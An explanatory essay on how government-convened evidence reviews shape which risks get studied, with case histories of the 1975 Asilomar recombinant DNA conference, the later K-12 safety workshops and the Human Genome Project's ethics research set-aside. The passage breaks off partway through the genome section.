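# How government-convened evidence reviews shape which AI risks get studied

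## What a government evidence review is and how it can move research money

A government evidence review is an assessment, ordered or paid for by a government, of what researchers know and don't know about a subject. Officials tend to want one when a technology is new, the public or the legislature has started to worry about it, and nobody in the responsible department can say whether the worry is justified. Governments have sought such advice on recombinant DNA, the human genome, nanotechnology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most reviews end with a list of research that the experts think is missing.

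When a government asks experts what is unknown about a technology, their answer may change what researchers go on to study, or the money may go where it was going anyway. The difference matters most for safety-relevant research, meaning research whose main aim is to find out whether and how a technology causes harm, or how to prevent it. For the older technologies, there are many years of later budgets to check for an effect, but for AI there are few.

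### Kinds of review and the steps they share

In a consensus study, an appointed committee must agree on its findings. Most reports of the US National Academies, private bodies chartered to advise the government, take this form. (The Academies long published their reports under the name National Research Council.) An invited workshop is quicker. A convener brings selected people together, usually for a few days, and someone writes up what they said. Participants don't have to agree, so they can raise unpopular worries more easily, but funders can also ignore those worries more easily. In a gap analysis, the funding agencies' own staff compare the research they need with the research they already fund, as US agencies did for the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology. In an international assessment, such as the International AI Safety Report, experts from many countries summarise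 the evidence for all their governments.

These exercises look different but go through much the same steps. Someone with authority gives a mandate, and someone writes a statement of task, which sets the question the panel must answer and limits what it may conclude. Someone then chooses the members, who decide what evidence to admit and agree on a text, unless a rapporteur writes it for them. The government may reply, and a budget eventually follows. A risk can drop out at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

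A risk can drop out before the review starts. The National Academies write in *Principles and practices that guide our work* that their work should have a sponsor or another decision maker who can act on the advice, and that the projects federal agencies pay for will change with federal priorities. That is a reasonable policy for advisers who want to be useful, but a risk that no agency considers its responsibility has no obvious sponsor. Mandates also lapse. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on outside advice to the US executive branch, a committee that the President or an agency sets up expires after two years unless someone renews it. Governments can also close committees early. Riddle (2026) reported in July, in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, that the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 committees.

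Much depends on the statement of task. Under the procedure the National Academies described in 2016, staff and sponsors work out the questions before anyone picks the committee, then use the resulting statement to decide what expertise the committee needs. So if the sponsor leaves out long-term environmental effects, the committee will probably also lack an ecologist who would notice the omission. An executive committee of the governing board must approve the task, and according to the National Academy of Engineering, this review often leads to changes and occasionally to the rejection of a study as badly framed. The National Academies also ask reviewers of a finished draft whether it covers the statement of task "without exceeding it", so a member who comes to think the question too narrow has little room to say so in print.

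### Who picks the panel

US rules on membership depend on who convened the group. When a federal agency sets up a panel that includes outsiders, the agency appoints the members and the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the panel may not meet until it has a charter stating its objectives and scope. Its meetings are normally open, and a federal official must attend each one and approve the agenda. Congress wants membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work to be done, with safeguards against undue influence from special interests or the appointing official. The Act doesn't cover groups made up only of federal employees, so it doesn't require balanced membership when agency staff carry out a gap analysis themselves.

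Courts enforce these rules, but usually late. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in forming a group whose work was part of an effort to undo the government's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). Another judge blocked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees to the main federal vaccine advisory committee. In October, a government lawyer argued that this ruling was keeping the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). Three watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight, have also sued the Pentagon over Project Meridian, a panel on the weapons and technologies of future wars.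 Their *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the panel works behind closed doors and that its members include leaders of defence contractors. They filed it on 2 November, less than three months before the panel's findings are due on 28 January.

The Act's definition of an advisory committee excludes the National Academies. Since 1997 they have followed separate rules, set out in the U.S. Code section *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. An agency may not use a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must publish members' names and short biographies, give the public a chance to comment, and do its best to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless it judges the conflict unavoidable and discloses it. Membership must be fairly balanced "as determined by the Academy", so the Academy both picks the panel and judges its balance.

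The Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) sets out how they judge who may serve. They look for a range of expertise, perspectives and backgrounds. Someone with strong opinions may serve if still open to persuasion, though the Academies may then need to add members who disagree. The rules on money are stricter. People may not serve if they hold $15,000 or more of stock in a company that the outcome could directly and predictably affect, or if they work for such a company or advise it for pay. The Academies make an exception when they call a conflict unavoidable, meaning they could find no other available expert with the required knowledge and no conflict. That exception could apply often in a field like AI, where much of the knowledge sits inside companies.

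Research grants won on merit, without conditions on the work or its publication, do not count as a conflict of interest. A panel on a field's research needs can therefore consist largely of people who will later compete for the money. Few other people are likely to know enough to serve, but this arrangement probably tilts the panel's list toward questions that researchers in the field already know how to ask. Members also serve as individual experts, not as representatives, so nobody on the panel has the job of speaking for the people exposed to the risk.

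Critics doubt that the conflict rules have always worked. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) pointed to a 2011 Academies report that argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of the panel's 19 members reportedly had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of the study. POGO is a campaigning group relying here on others' reporting, and the ties do not prove that the report was influenced, but nine of 19 is a large share. The rules also cover only committees that write findings and recommendations. *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence*, a page on the Academies' website, indicates that a separate policy covers committees that plan workshops, although the choice of participants largely determines a workshop's outcome.

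### From evidence to a reply

Once appointed, the members have to decide what counts as evidence. The National Academies say they will not take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". They cannot mean this very strictly, because they also publish research agendas, which list open questions. But the rule is a problem for new technologies, where the evidence on a suspected harm may be thin because nobody has funded the studies. If a panel sets the harm aside for lack of evidence, those studies become less likely to be funded.

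The members must then agree on wording. If three people on a committee of twelve fear a particular harm and nine doubt it, the sentence all twelve accept will usually be milder than the three wanted. In an Academies study, anonymous independent reviewers then examine the draft. Budgetary recommendations may need further institutional review, so the sentences most likely to move money are among the most reviewed. Drafts and review documents stay confidential even after publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing risk was cut at this stage or never came up.

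Governments generally do not have to respond to evidence reviews. One exception is in the U.S. Code. When a committee that advises the President submits a public report to him, he or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what they propose to do, or why they will do nothing. This requirement does not cover committees that advise agencies, or the National Academies. Even after a favorable response, officials have to decide what to do, legislators have to appropriate money, and a funding agency has to turn the recommendation into grants.

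### Three ways of paying for research

If a panel recommends more research on whether a new material damages the lungs, the effect of that recommendation depends a good deal on how the funder hands out money.

Under responsive-mode funding, researchers propose their own projects and the funder chooses among them mainly on scientific merit. The recommendation comes with no money. At most it prompts a few toxicologists to apply and gives them something to cite. Their proposals then compete with everyone else's, and reviewers may find a careful dose study useful but dull. *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?*, a case study of tuberculosis, raises a similar worry. Academics rate most proposals, even within priority areas, so they may become gatekeepers who favour filling gaps in knowledge over producing findings that patients could use. This idea rests on interviews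 with a limited number of informants, and the paper presents it as something to test.

In directed funding, a funder chooses the questions, commits money to them and invites bids. This gives the lung studies a budget, but they also need people able to do them. The UK health service once ran such a programme on how to get research findings into practice, starting from 20 priority areas. According to *Lessons from the evaluation of the UK's NHS R&D Implementation Methods Programme*, the first round produced studies in 13 of them. Interviewees recalled that it was too early to fund anything in some areas, that nobody knew at the outset which ones, and that the commissioners tended to favour what seemed achievable.

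A set-aside is a fixed share of a programme's budget reserved for one kind of research. Here the lung studies compete only with other studies of harm. The reserved sum rises and falls automatically with the programme's budget, so no one has to argue for an increase each year. A 2 per cent share of a $500 million programme is $10 million, and it becomes $20 million if the programme doubles. The weakness is that managers have a reason to label as much research as they can as studies of harm, and a loosely related project fills the quota as well as a good lung study does.

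### Undone science and boundary work

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that some group says is needed but that goes unfunded or ignored. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) explains it mainly in terms of power. Elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and research is expensive, so knowledge tends to follow the assumptions and interests of the privileged. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency. One of their four cases concerns chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. Industry and federal regulators looked for dangerous substances one at a time. Critics, including Greenpeace and an official US–Canadian commission, argued that there were far too many substances for this ever to work, and wanted governments to treat the whole class as suspect. The two sides therefore disagreed about what research was missing. A panel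 convened on the regulators' terms would have listed untested chemicals, and would probably never have considered research into alternatives to chlorine.

But many questions go unfunded because they are too vague to answer, premature, or not worth the cost. Frickel and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that a research community may see a movement's undone science as "negative knowledge", which it considers dangerous or not worth pursuing. They also found some science "undoable", such as screening chlorinated chemicals one by one. Calling a question undone science therefore doesn't show who is right. It is more useful to ask whether anyone competent considered the question and rejected it for stated reasons. If so, that is ordinary scientific judgement, and others can dispute the reasons. If nobody considered it, the review is at fault, even if the question later turns out to be a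 bad one.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists describe science to set it apart socially from other activities, often to protect their authority, resources or independence. One of his examples is a 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel on whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military. The panel distinguished firmly between basic research in universities and its technological use, and concluded that almost all the leaks came from the latter. Elsewhere in the same report, where it wanted to remind legislators what science does for technology, it made the distinction less firmly. Gieryn argues that the panel's advice suited the profession, but leaves open whether it was good for national security. Sheila Jasanoff also discussed boundary work in *The Fifth Branch* (1990),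 a book on US regulatory agencies and their scientific advisers. According to the glossary entry *Boundary work*, she studied the strategic division between scientific and political tasks and found that the boundary blurs. Boundary work is easy to miss in an evidence review, where a risk can be dropped from the agenda because someone calls it "speculative" or "really a policy question", without anyone having argued that it is small.

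### How to tell whether money moved

Judging whether a review affected funding requires figures for several years before and after it, since grants take time to come through and funding varies from year to year. It also requires a consistent definition of which funding counts and a guess at what funders would have done without the review.

Suppose a hypothetical programme spends $10 million on safety-relevant research when a panel reports and $16 million four years later. The panel can take credit for at most $2 million of that increase, because the whole programme grew by 40 per cent and safety spending would have reached $14 million by keeping pace. If $3 million of the $16 million went to types of project that nobody had previously labelled as safety research, spending under the old definition is only $13 million, which is $1 million short of keeping pace. The same comparison may show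 that a review that seems to have failed had some success, because safety spending that stays flat while the rest of the programme falls by a third has done rather well.

The least certain part is the guess about what would have happened without the review. Growth in the whole programme is a crude baseline. A neighbouring field that no panel reviewed, or another country, can also serve as a comparison. It also helps to check whether the agency had planned the increase before it commissioned the review, because funders sometimes ask for advice they have already decided to take.

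Panels have long listed priorities for health research, but people have seldom checked what happened to the lists, as Synnot, Tong and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group's systematic review priority-setting project*. They assessed the process and outcomes of their own exercise against a ten-element framework. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians had agreed on a top ten of research questions. Interviews like these can show how a priority was taken up or lost, but they are poorly suited to measuring how much money moved.

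*Prioritising health research in KwaZulu-Natal* provides a more direct test, from South Africa. It compares the priority questions identified by an exercise in the province with the titles of the research projects that followed, which the researchers believed nobody had done before. Some broad themes matched closely, but the narrower themes within them often did not. Elsewhere, priority questions went unanswered or researchers studied topics that were not on the list. Titles don't show how much money each project received, though, and the themes could also have matched because local researchers already planned to study them.

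Reviews of priority-setting exercises have not settled how far priorities have informed research funding. Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries*, searched for exercises published from 1990 to early 2012 and set out to determine their methods and outcomes. A later overview of reviews, *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes*, still leaves the funding question to future work. The lists themselves may be part of the problem. *Ethics and health research priority setting* describes a count by Robert Terry and colleagues of the research priorities that World Health Organization programmes issued between 2002 and 2017. They found 2,145 priorities across 73 diseases and topics, enough that many grants would match one by chance. Most of the priorities came from expert consultation, and few came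 from any published method. The tuberculosis study reports a recurring complaint that priority lists are too broad to shape investment.

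## Recombinant DNA: the workshops of 1975 to 1979

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species into the cells of another. The technique, recombinant DNA, usually starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. A researcher cuts the plasmid open with an enzyme, mixes it with similarly cut DNA from a fly, a frog or a person, and puts the hybrid loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA too. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the added DNA at less than one part in a thousand of the DNA the bacterium already has.

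The usual host, though, was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. He postponed the last step after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. By 1974 the worry covered other experiments as well. Researchers might make a gut bacterium that resisted antibiotics, produced a toxin or carried tumour-virus genes, and a technician might carry it out of the laboratory in their gut. Nobody had seen this happen, but nobody could rule it out. Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the answers would have to come from the suspect experiments themselves. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the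 main funder of this research, from 1975 to 1981. He had a stake in the events, but he worked from the archives and the conference tapes.

### Asilomar: the guests and the agenda

The researchers themselves asked for the review. At a June 1973 conference on nucleic acids, they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and he chose six colleagues, who met for one day in April 1974. Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist whose work the group's advice would restrict, had reportedly asked to join, and Berg had turned him down. In July the group called on scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards,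 and proposed an international meeting.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists the National Academy of Sciences as sponsor and the National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, as funders. The organisers were Berg, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Maxine Singer of NIH. Berg took suggestions but chose the guests himself. He invited about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists and about 90 of them American. Nobody came to represent an organisation. Four lawyers and a few company scientists attended, along with sixteen journalists, who promised to file no stories until the meeting ended.

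Few of the participants knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, challenged members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that no ecologists with a global point of view had attended. Science for the People, a watchdog group that included bacterial geneticists, sent an open letter asking scientists to continue the pause until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Berg had invited one of the signers, who did not come.

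The organisers had also decided what kind of question the meeting would address. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) says the meeting was to review scientific progress and discuss "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards". *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a recent history of the debate in Boston, describes this as asking under what conditions the research should proceed, not whether it should.

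The Asilomar organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, and accounts differ about why. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they feared alarmist overreactions and justified the exclusion by saying that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the subject. Three months after the conference, Baltimore (1975) wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the question had not come up because the organisers were more concerned about the public health consequences of current research. He then asked whether the convention applied to recombinant DNA at all. If the organisers did rely on the treaty in February, they evidently had not confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA. In June 1982, NIH's advisory committee decided against adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines because its members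 considered the convention's prohibitions broad enough.

Ethics came closer to being discussed. On the third evening Daniel Singer, a lawyer and vice president of the Hastings Institute, a bioethics centre, spoke on the responsibilities of scientists, with what the programme calls a "touch on ethical issues". The other evening talks covered legal liability and the institutions that would administer any guidelines. The historian of science Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, complained that the organisers had excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and had concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Grace (2015) likewise writes that the organisers explicitly excluded social and military concerns, in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk.

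The organising committee drafted a statement on the last night and had until noon the next day to win agreement. After a morning of amendments from the floor, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Anderson said later that he voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The near-unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of the participants' views than it looks.

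### The guidelines and the question about K-12

The day after Asilomar ended, NIH's advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. In June 1976 Fredrickson issued full guidelines. They graded laboratories from P1, equivalent to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in air-tight cabinets. They also graded organisms, following an idea Asilomar had popularized called biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The basic choice was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. Riskier work required a weaker version of K-12, such as one that depended on nutrients scarce in nature or died in sunlight. NIH specified the laboratory and organism grades for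 each type of experiment and prohibited some experiments. At first the rules bound only NIH-supported researchers, but other federal agencies soon adopted them.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. Showing that K-12 was safe would therefore free most of the field from restrictions.

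Scientists took up the question at three meetings. The first, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 1976, was small and preparatory. The second, held in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, mattered most. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists behind the 1976 rules should have consulted other disciplines, above all experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. Infection experts attended the Falmouth meeting, and one of them, Sherwood Gorbach, chaired it.

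Szybalski's report, *A Workshop on Studies for Assessment of Potential Risks*, carried the meeting's formal title, which covered recombinant DNA experiments in general. The version in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had a narrower title, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, which fits the finding better. Gorbach reported to Fredrickson that the participants agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen through the insertion of foreign DNA. Talbot, by then a senior NIH official, later summarised the consensus as being that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A bacterium that makes one technician ill is a pathogen without being an epidemic one, so the official history went further than the agreement Gorbach reported.

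At the third meeting, at Ascot in England in January 1978, virologists from the United States and Europe considered whether viral DNA inside K-12 was more dangerous than the virus it came from. They thought it was generally less dangerous.

NIH was already rewriting the rules while these meetings went on. At a public hearing in December 1977, Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, thought the evidence showed the research to be much less dangerous than people had assumed. The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977) reports his remark that even Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and prominent opponent, admitted there was little danger of an epidemic. King's concession covered only epidemics. Congress was losing interest over the same months. Members had introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house.

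The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the laboratory requirements for many K-12 experiments and stopped requiring many investigators to send it the details. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines. In February 1982 the advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary, voting 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee had begun as 14 scientists, but after the 1978 revision it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health.

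### Feeding polyoma virus to mice

Most of the reasoning at Falmouth rested on what microbiologists already knew about gut bacteria. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested one danger directly. They chose the polyoma virus, which causes tumours in mice and infects them in very small doses, so a failure to infect would be informative. Their group inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and looked for infection. They also tested the hybrid DNA on its own.

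For comparison, the researchers needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was on its own, without any bacterium. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), co-written by Rowe and Martin, reports the tests. Injected DNA infected mice at doses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram, but it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the infective injected dose, did not become infected. The mouse gut was evidently a good barrier, which mattered because swallowing is a likely way for a laboratory worker to take in a stray bacterium.

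The K-12 bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice by either route. Some preparations containing two copies of the viral genome joined end to end did cause infections when researchers injected them, though far less readily than the virus itself. These results are reassuring about one virus in one animal, but they provide little evidence about genes whose products do harm without any infection. The injections also showed that researchers could build an infectious recombinant molecule, if they put it in the right place.

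People who feared the technology also opposed the experiment. In May 1977 a plaintiff sued to stop it under the law that requires environmental impact statements, and in March 1978 the court ruled for the government.

By the time the results appeared in 1979, NIH had already issued its relaxed guidelines. NIH was even slower with a wider programme of safety-relevant research. The advisory committee that the government set up in October 1974 was meant partly to advise on a programme for evaluating the biological and ecological hazards, but NIH did not publish its first risk-assessment plan until April 1979. It made the plan final that September. A workshop followed in 1980, and updated plans in 1981 and 1982. Talbot writes that risk-assessment experiments supplied part of the scientific support for changing the rules over time. That may well be true of the later exemptions, but the large change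 of December 1978 came before the plan.

It is unclear how much NIH spent on this research. Talbot's history gives a date for each plan and Johnson's chronology includes the first, but neither gives a sum, so they don't show whether safety-relevant research grew faster or slower than the field, which was growing very quickly. Scientists had already thought about the cost of safety. At an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants. He suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Watson answered that the dead might have no connection with the work, and that the National Cancer Institute had to pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. NIH faced much the same choice with K-12. Once it had declared the strain harmless,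 most laboratories no longer needed expensive containment and had less reason to ask for studies of the risk.

### What the K-12 question left out

Susan Wright, a historian at the University of Michigan, gives the best-known critical account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She covers the meetings at Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot in a chapter called "Defusing the Controversy", and the failure of legislation in the next. She criticizes NIH and its advisers for replacing the broad question of what harm recombinant DNA might do with one that had a reassuring answer, whether K-12 could start an epidemic.

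Changing the question in this way does leave out some hazards. K-12 can pass a plasmid to a tougher gut bacterium without living long in the gut itself, and the 1974 letter had given the exchange of DNA with other gut organisms as an example of the danger. Grace lists other fears from the time, including bacteria that digest cellulose, proteins that would cause trouble if gut bacteria made them, immune reactions and new plant diseases. Most of these have little to do with an epidemic of K-12. Not all of them were fanciful, since much of the research aimed to make bacteria produce active human proteins such as insulin.

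Critics can fairly say that the exemptions relied on the hazard that experts had examined most closely, but it would be too strong to say that the other hazards went unstudied. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, brought to Asilomar experimental evidence that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. NIH also held separate meetings on viruses and on plant pathogens before the 1978 revision.

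In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, Wright also describes Asilomar as political from the start, a way to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She says Berg and his colleagues therefore had to exclude "the most fundamental questions" about military, industrial and medical uses. The timing fits her account, since the NIH advisory committee existed four months before the conference, but it does not show motive. Nobody at the conference discussed weapons, though Baltimore's letter suggests that at least some of the organisers cared about them and thought they should be dealt with later.

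Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is more concerned with procedure. Fredrickson summarises his objections to the choice of participants, the way they reached decisions, the limits on what they could discuss, the public's absence and the handling of dissent. Krimsky thought the organisers could have taken nominations from health organisations in infectious disease and immunology, issued an open request for papers, and approached environmental and occupational health groups. He admitted that they would then have risked losing control of the issues. The organisers were doing boundary work when they picked a question that molecular biologists could answer by themselves, and Krimsky's remedies would have removed that advantage.

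Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides some evidence of what a different panel might have done. In 1976 its city council halted the higher-containment research at Harvard and MIT for six months and appointed a board of local people to study it. The board included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. Talbot writes that none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few added restrictions. This counts against the idea that only an insiders' meeting would have let the research continue, and against the scientists' fear that the public would shut it down. The board did, however, start from guidelines that the scientists had already written.

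### How the participants answered, and what experience shows

Most of the people who first raised concerns later became less worried. By late 1977, members of Berg's 1974 committee were stressing that they had acted on conjecture, without scientific evidence of a hazard, and that the situation had changed strikingly since. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist who had halted his own experiments in 1974 and called for tighter restrictions, came to regard K-12 work as harmless and pressed for looser rules. The conference left out biological weapons, and Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. Grace also reports that Berg considered the conference's encouragement of physical safety precautions in laboratories one of its most important results. She thinks they were the only major measure that would have been worthwhile even if the feared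 hazards had never existed.

Later experience supports them on K-12. Talbot, writing after about ten years of experiments and millions of recombinant clones, reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. In *E. coli K12 as part of biol. safety measure* (2021), the BVL, the German federal office responsible for gene technology, reviewed the survival studies. It found that K-12 strains disappear from the human intestine within six days of being swallowed, do not settle permanently in mice, and cannot colonise even rats that have no competing gut bacteria.

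This record vindicates the Falmouth participants on the question they answered, but it is weaker evidence on the ones they set aside. Laboratories worked under containment in the early years, so the absence of accidents shows partly that the precautions did no harm, and perhaps that they worked. Slow effects are also hard to see unless somebody looks for them. In the 1950s SV40 contaminated polio vaccines that several million people received. Scientists at the 1973 Asilomar meeting could find no change in cancer rates, but recognised that they would need a fuller search to be certain. A good record with K-12 cannot settle questions about weapons or human genetic engineering, where the danger lies in what people intend. Fredrickson asked that nobody judge Asilomar by the hazards that failed to appear, because its participants could not have known the outcome, and the same rule ought to apply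 to the critics of 1975.

### Fifty years on

In February 2025 Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for four days to discuss the future of biotechnology. That was twice as many guests as Berg had. Campos had held preparatory meetings in Houston, Paris and New York, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

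Much of the argument around the anniversary was about what people should remember. In an essay for *Science*, whose abstract the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Benjamin Hurlbut argued that the legacy of 1975 is less any particular rule than the approach of scientists governing themselves and expecting public trust in return. *CRISPR Democracy*, an earlier article on gene editing that he wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology, made a similar point and called the version people cite "Asilomar-in-memory", a mythic construct. The historical record at least partly supports them, since scientists who hold up Asilomar as a model seldom mention the hurried vote or that infection experts became involved only two years later.

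Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian at the University of Manchester, returned to the weapons question, which Biosafety Now also took up in its account of the anniversary. The South Seattle Emerald doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 meeting, because nearly everyone in the field now has a financial stake in the result. AI came up mostly in passing. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay warned that it could speed up the misuse of new biological techniques by hostile states or groups. Campos uses the Cambridge hearings to draw a comparison with AI. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents him as someone who can explain what the hearings suggest about governing it and about who gets a say.

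## The Human Genome Project: a reserved share for ethical, legal and social research

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to map and sequence the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. In the United States, NIH and the Department of Energy shared the work. Recombinant DNA had raised fears of laboratory infection, but the genome project raised fears about what others might do with genetic information. An insurer could turn away a healthy woman whose genes suggested she would later develop cancer, or an employer could refuse to hire her, years before medicine had any treatment to offer her.

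The project's leaders reserved part of its budget for research on what they called the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of its work. NIH has kept this set-aside for more than three decades, so spending on this research is easier to trace than in most fields.

### From a press conference to a legal floor

In September 1986 a National Research Council committee began considering whether the country should launch the Human Genome Project. In February 1988 it recommended going ahead, with NIH in a central role, and two months later a panel for the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, agreed, according to the overview *The Human Genome Project*. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) note in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that both reports discussed ethical and social issues. But historians of the programme generally trace the money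 for studying those issues to one official.

That official was James Watson, who had voted against the Asilomar statement in 1975. In October 1988, at the press conference announcing his appointment as head of NIH's genome office, he said that people were afraid of genetic knowledge and that "we should devote real money to discussing these issues". *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected.

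People have disagreed about why James Watson set aside money for ethical, legal and social research. In a chapter of *Society's Choices* (1995), the science policy consultant Kathi Hanna reports that some observers saw the money as an "unavoidable political tax" that a shrewd Watson paid to get his science done. Others thought he wanted to head off premature regulation. People who had worked closely with him told her that he truly believed the issues were too important to leave to scientists.

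The Energy Department needed more persuasion. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, learned that the department had reserved nothing for ethics research, and told its official that a set-aside would show whether it was serious. Watson warned the department that if it did not fund ethics directly, "Congress will chop your head off". The department settled on 3 per cent.

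NIH also began at 3 per cent, in fiscal 1990. Its share rose to 4.7 per cent the next year and averaged 5.1 per cent from 1992 to 1995, according to the *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project. Congress set a legal minimum only in June 1993, in the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993*. NIH was already spending that much, so the law protected the share without raising it.

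The text, now in *42 U.S.C. § 285s*, requires the director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's appropriation for proposals on the ethical issues. The minimum lapses for a year if the director certifies to Congress that too few of these proposals meet the requirements for funding, so NIH does not have to fund poor work to meet the quota.

### The working group and the grants

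NIH and the Energy Department shared an advisory panel, the Joint Working Group on Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues, which first met in September 1989. Its chair was Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist who led the Hereditary Disease Foundation, and its other six members came from genetics, law and ethics. Formally, they were temporary consultants who served at the pleasure of the genome director. One of them, the molecular biologist Jonathan Beckwith, was sceptical of the whole project, and a fellow member told Hanna that Watson had strongly wanted him on the panel.

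Groups for disabled people and for families with genetic diseases repeatedly asked for seats on the working group. It responded by inviting as many outsiders as it had members to each meeting, depending on the topic. Its main topics included health insurance, yet no member represented insurers, employers, employees or consumers. The insurance task force it set up in 1991 did include insurers and consumer groups.

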